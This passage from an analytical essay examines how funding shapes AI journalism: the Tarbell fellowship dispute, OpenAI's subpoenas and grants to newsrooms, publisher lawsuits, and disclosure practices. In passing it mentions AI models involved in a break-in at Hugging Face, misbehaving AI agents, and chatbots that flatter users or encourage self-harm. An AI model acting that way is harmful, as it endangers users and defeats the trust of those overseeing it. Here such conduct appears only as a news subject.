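Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of divided audiences places every reader on a single line. If that line runs from "AI is harmless" to "AI is deadly", the model correctly predicts that All-In would play the warning down and that newsletters for worried readers would play it up. But it also places Sacks close to Bode, since both told their audiences not to believe the warning. In the model, outlets that close together compete for the same readers, yet few of Bode's subscribers seem likely to leave him for All-In.

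The table compares four accounts that dismissed the alarm or called it hype.

| Source | Audience | Income | Who supposedly gains from the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-In | Founders and investors | Events and products; hosts' own investments | People who want to regulate AI |
| Bode | Critics of corporate power | Paid subscriptions | Tech companies and the press |
| Jones | Opponents of AI's harms | Optional paid subscriptions | Tech companies selling shares |
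| Prévost | Followers of press criticism | Site subscriptions | The AI industry |

These audiences seem to differ more over whom they distrust than over whether AI is about to kill them. The model could include this as a second line, for trust in AI companies. Each writer's account is then close to what his readers already believed, because investors read that regulators were manipulating them and critics of big business read that big business was. Party politics would work poorly in place of that line, since both the left and the right split over Coxon.

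Readers' appetite for alarm also influenced titles, and even writers who thought the alarm absurd used it to attract readers. All-In put "AI Kills Everybody" in its title, Bode put the end of the world in his, and Prévost wrote in the title that AI would kill us all.

Someone who read all the coverage would be fairly well informed about this case. Goertzel described Coxon's past, Axios reported which shares he gave up and which he kept, Forlini supplied the missing evidence, and Hubinger's reply confirmed that insiders were afraid. The reader would still have to check Bode's claim about sentience against Coxon's post.

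Events are unlikely to show soon whether any of these accounts is right, even if the decade passes safely. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk is equally likely to be Hubinger's 10% or one in a thousand. After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 47%. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are a better test, because investigators can establish what the models did and compare it with what each outlet told its readers.

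## Coverage paid for by grants and AI companies: the Tarbell dispute

Grants and corporate deals could free journalists from the pressure newsletter writers face to please paying readers, or could just give them funders to please instead. The best-known argument about this is over the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays reporters to cover AI at major news outlets. Most of its money comes from donors who worry about AI risk. OpenAI objected to this funding after one of Tarbell's reporters wrote about the company for NBC News.

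### A story about subpoenas

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The groups called the demands overly broad and suspected that OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the groups, republished part of the story as *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued all the subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, and suggested that the groups had links to him.

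Fortune's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) had already described a viral thread on X in which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, replied that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to uncover any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon defended the company's reasons for the subpoenas and did not deny that it had sent them.

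OpenAI then complained privately to NBC. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported for Semafor that the company objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the facts in the story. One of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risk and appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note about the connection. Neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner, which had attacked the fellowship a few weeks earlier, identified a factual error in NBC's story.

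The central claim, that OpenAI had subpoenaed the groups, was unusually easy to check because the groups had the subpoenas and OpenAI knew whether it had sent them. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, and a reporter's sympathies could influence the choice of words or sources on that question. Who pays the reporter's salary is therefore a good reason to read the story carefully, but not to doubt that the subpoenas existed.

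### A reporter the newsroom does not pay

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme for journalists and subject-matter experts. Applicants take a work test and interview with Tarbell, then with newsrooms. Successful applicants spend three months learning about AI and journalism, then work as reporters for nine months, with a possible one-year extension. Salaries range from $75,000 to $135,000. Tarbell's partners include CBS News, Fortune, NPR and Newcomer.

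News outlets have a financial reason to accept fellows. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Semafor also had a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

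Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of grants, counts about $26 million in donations to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. Of that, 89% came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation that manages the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another 8% came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. The institute gave $150,000, less than 1%. The total is probably slightly too low, because Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists donors that the database omits, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation.

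OpenAI had therefore complained about a minor donor, the Future of Life Institute. In 2025 Tarbell paid fellows up to $70,000. If each donor had covered the same share of every stipend, the institute would have contributed about $400 to the largest. Its share was somewhat larger at the time of the NBC story, since the $26 million includes later gifts. Coefficient Giving is a much more important donor, and Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to distrust Tarbell as well as an ideological one. But Tani also found that fellows had criticised both companies.

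Tarbell relies on one foundation, Coefficient Giving, for most of its income and could lose that money through a single decision. Newton relies on readers, and thousands of them would each have to cancel to put him out of business.

### What the donors hope for

Open Philanthropy had aims beyond supporting good journalism when it funded the fellowship. It recommended an early $575,000 grant as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". In an appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center listed journalists' scepticism about powerful AI and its dangers among the obstacles to good coverage. It wanted newsrooms to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, told potential applicants that journalists can "drive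 engagement with specific policy proposals".

Those passages addressed people who already cared about AI risk and might give money or apply. A year later, in an announcement to newsrooms, Tarbell instead emphasised that recipients would keep complete control of their reporting (reproduced in Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a donor may hope that better-informed reporters will take AI risk more seriously without telling them what to write.

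Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that the organisation "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media also said that fellows worked under the outlets' own editors. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. This was a fair answer to the complaint about NBC, but not to the broader objection from people who favour rapid AI development that news outlets are accepting free labour from one side of a debate.

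Tarbell can influence coverage without directing it, because it chooses whom to train and which subjects to teach. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles about AI a month, five of them about risks. If a fellow adds four more about risks, all of them accurate, risk articles rise from 50% to 64% of the total. Whether this makes the newspaper more slanted depends on whether it had neglected risks before. Much of the research on AI journalism before ChatGPT found that coverage followed the industry's lead, so more scrutiny may have made it more balanced.

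Fellows probably also adapt to the newsrooms they join, as journalists did in research by Boxell and colleagues. That should limit Tarbell's influence on each article, but not its influence on how many articles about AI risk an outlet has the staff to produce.

### The evidence against the fellows

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It said many of their angles were popular with AI safety advocates in the effective altruism movement. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, bias, the energy that data centres use, and chatbots that might encourage self-harm.

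This is weak evidence of a donor's influence. Reporters without grants write about the same subjects, and the review did not compare the fellows with them. Most of the examples concern present harms, which critics of extinction warnings often want journalists to cover more. The Examiner also observed that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a reason to publish such articles whoever pays the reporter. Some fellows also wrote positive articles. One at the South China Morning Post reported that AI had made a Chinese company's researchers more efficient, then reported days later that flattery from AI models might harm mental health.

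Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher whom several fellows had interviewed, thought they made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He wrote that they had read his papers and asked critical questions about their limitations. Hobbhahn recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in the same comment, so he is not a neutral judge. His praise and the Examiner's criticism could both be correct, since a reporter can get every fact right while choosing subjects that a donor cares about.

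Later attacks were cruder. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traced the money to "a left-wing tech billionaire", which would count against Tarbell with conservative readers regardless of what its fellows had written. Even the $7,600 in the headline is less than the $11,000 subsidy that Martin and colleagues estimated for one more investigative article.

Tani thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, but he advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He asked an expert on media ethics in non-profits for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

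### Choosing people who already agree

In October 2026 Tarbell began funding whole newsrooms as well as individual reporters. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it planned to spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants were $480,000 for Machine Gods, Casey Newton and Kevin Roose's new podcast with NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence. Tarbell's priorities include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, as well as AI's effect on jobs and "transformative potential". Tarbell chooses which subjects to fund, and the recipients decide what to report about them.

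Newton and Roose (2026) called their approach "AI realism" in *Introducing Machine Gods* and argued that the news media needed more of it. Their first episode covered misbehaving AI agents, and in the second they interviewed two safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. These subjects suit a donor worried about AI risk, but Newton had argued since 2024 that AI was "real and dangerous", so the grant cannot explain why he holds that view. The grant looks more like a donor's version of reader selection, in which the donor finds people who already agree and helps them reach a larger audience.

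Newton had already worked with Tarbell through Platformer, and Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The show will run twice a week, so if the grant had to last a year, it would come to about $4,600 an episode, compared with the roughly $120,000 that TBPN expected from its sponsors. The hosts will therefore probably still need an audience.

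Transformer, Tarbell's own publication, depends much less on readers. It had about 6,000 subscribers in September 2025 and carries no advertising. If 5% of them paid $70 a year, as in the earlier estimate of Zitron's income, they would bring in $21,000, which would not pay one reporter. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder. It says the editors see a real chance of AI radically reshaping society and posing large-scale risks, and promises to publish other views too. Transformer's staff can annoy subscribers without losing the publication much income, but would find it harder to abandon the view of AI on which it is based.

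Other donors pay for coverage with a different emphasis. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* complained in 2026 that technology companies were promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives". The Pulitzer Center gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each to investigate matters such as surveillance, data centres and governments' use of AI. Each fellow must now plan how the findings will reach people who can use them. If Tarbell's fellowship gives a donor's concerns more space in the news, so does the Pulitzer Center's. A newsroom that hosted fellows from both would cover a wider range of subjects than either donor alone would choose.

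Researchers could measure the influence of both programmes by comparing what fellows wrote before, during and after their grants. They would also need to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, because people who apply to Tarbell may already want to write about AI risk. If the successful applicants began to write more about the donor's favourite subjects and the others did not, the programme would be the likely cause.

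### Money from the AI companies

AI companies also give journalism a lot of money, and much of the reporting is about them. The table compares some of their payments with Tarbell's new grants.

| Payment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the American Journalism Project, two deals | $10 million, plus $8 million in credits | AI tools and grants for non-profit local newsrooms |
| OpenAI to the Lenfest Institute, September 2026 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | AI engineers in local newsrooms |
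| OpenAI to Axios, 2025 | Undisclosed | Four local newsrooms for three years |
| Amazon to the New York Times | Reportedly $20–25 million a year | Licence to use articles |
| Tarbell to Machine Gods, October 2026 | $480,000 | Podcast about AI |
| Tarbell to NPR, October 2026 | $250,000 | Reporting on AI, money and politics |

The first two rows total $28 million, slightly more than all the donations to Tarbell in Manifund's database, but nearly half of that $28 million is credit for using OpenAI's own products. Amazon pays one newspaper nearly as much each year as Tarbell received from all those donations combined.

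OpenAI mostly pays for tools rather than articles about AI. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* describes newsrooms that used the money for translation, data analysis and messages to donors. The Lenfest programme has placed AI engineers in 11 news organisations. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that one at the Philadelphia Inquirer built a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archive. Lenfest will not fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporters.

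In September 2026 OpenAI extended this support to future journalists, announcing more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at two American journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026). It also said that a training programme it supports had served over 165 newsrooms abroad. Tom Rubin, who oversees its deals with publishers, told Axios that OpenAI saw its local news partnerships as part of its mission, not as a commercial necessity. The partnerships could still benefit the business, since a newsroom that builds its systems with free credits may become a paying customer when the credits run out.

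The Axios deal went further because it paid for reporting. OpenAI agreed to fund newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. According to Nieman Lab, this was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms directly. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, called the sum "significant" but said "nothing we do depends on OpenAI". He planned to keep the newsrooms open if the money stopped, because he expected them to approach profitability within three years.

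Opposition to data centres has made AI a local story, so a newsroom in one of those cities might have to report on a building that OpenAI wants to use. Axios has covered some criticism of its funder, including in an interview with Jacob Coxon about his warning. But that story was so large that people would have noticed if Axios had ignored it. Any effect of the money would be easier to find in smaller stories that only Axios had the chance to publish.

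### Publishers who sue

Some publishers have a financial interest on the other side. Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) counted nearly 20 media groups that had licensing deals with OpenAI by December 2025 and described a long list of others suing it for copyright infringement. Nine regional publishers demanded more than $10 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times was suing OpenAI while licensing its articles to Amazon.

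OpenAI disputes the Times's case in public as well as in court. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that a judge dismissed some of the claims in August 2026, and accuses the newspaper of invading users' privacy by demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Readers might therefore wonder whether a harsh article about OpenAI in the Times is meant to help the newspaper's lawsuit, just as they might question the motives for a favorable one in Axios.

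To find out whether publishers act on these interests, researchers would need to compare them with newspapers that have neither a deal nor a lawsuit. Suppose 50% of a newspaper's articles about OpenAI are critical before it sues the company and 65% are critical afterwards. If the share at uninvolved newspapers rises from 50% to 60% over the same period, events explain most of the change, and the lawsuit could account for only about five percentage points.

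The Times is another useful comparison because it is suing OpenAI and is paid by Amazon under a licence. If the lawsuit and the licence influenced its journalists, its articles should become harsher on OpenAI and gentler on Amazon than those of newspapers with no such ties. Researchers could take the dates from the public list of deals and disputes kept by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

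### What readers are told

Outlets differ in how much they tell readers about these interests, and in where they do it.

| Outlet | Interest | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Tarbell, partly funded by a group in the story, paid the reporter | Note added after OpenAI complained |
| Axios | OpenAI licenses its archive and funds local newsrooms | Note at the end of an article about OpenAI's grants |
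| Platformer | Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic | Line at the top of columns about AI |
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving is the main funder | Policy page, and notes in stories about its funders |

Newton puts his disclosure first, so even readers who stop after a paragraph will see it. The Axios article, which presented OpenAI's grants favourably, placed its disclosure so late that someone could read most of the article without reaching it. Transformer goes beyond disclosure by barring reporters from covering an AI company that employs their spouse. That rule would stop Newton from writing about Anthropic.

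Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, according to Abu-Fadel. In September 2026 it also returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business.

Outlets often disclose a donor only when a story names it, which misses less direct interests. NBC's note named the Future of Life Institute, which had given Tarbell very little. An article about AI regulation might mention neither that institute nor Coefficient Giving, even though the subject matters to both. Outlets would inform readers better by naming Tarbell and its largest donor on every article by a fellow.

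Non-profit newsrooms have a stricter model. Proof News follows the Institute for Nonprofit News's standard, under which a newsroom keeps "a firewall between news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue". The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, has published guidelines to help donors manage conflicts of interest, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*. A firewall needs different people to handle the money and the reporting. NBC and NPR can arrange that, but someone who writes a newsletter alone handles both and sees the cancellations that follow an article.
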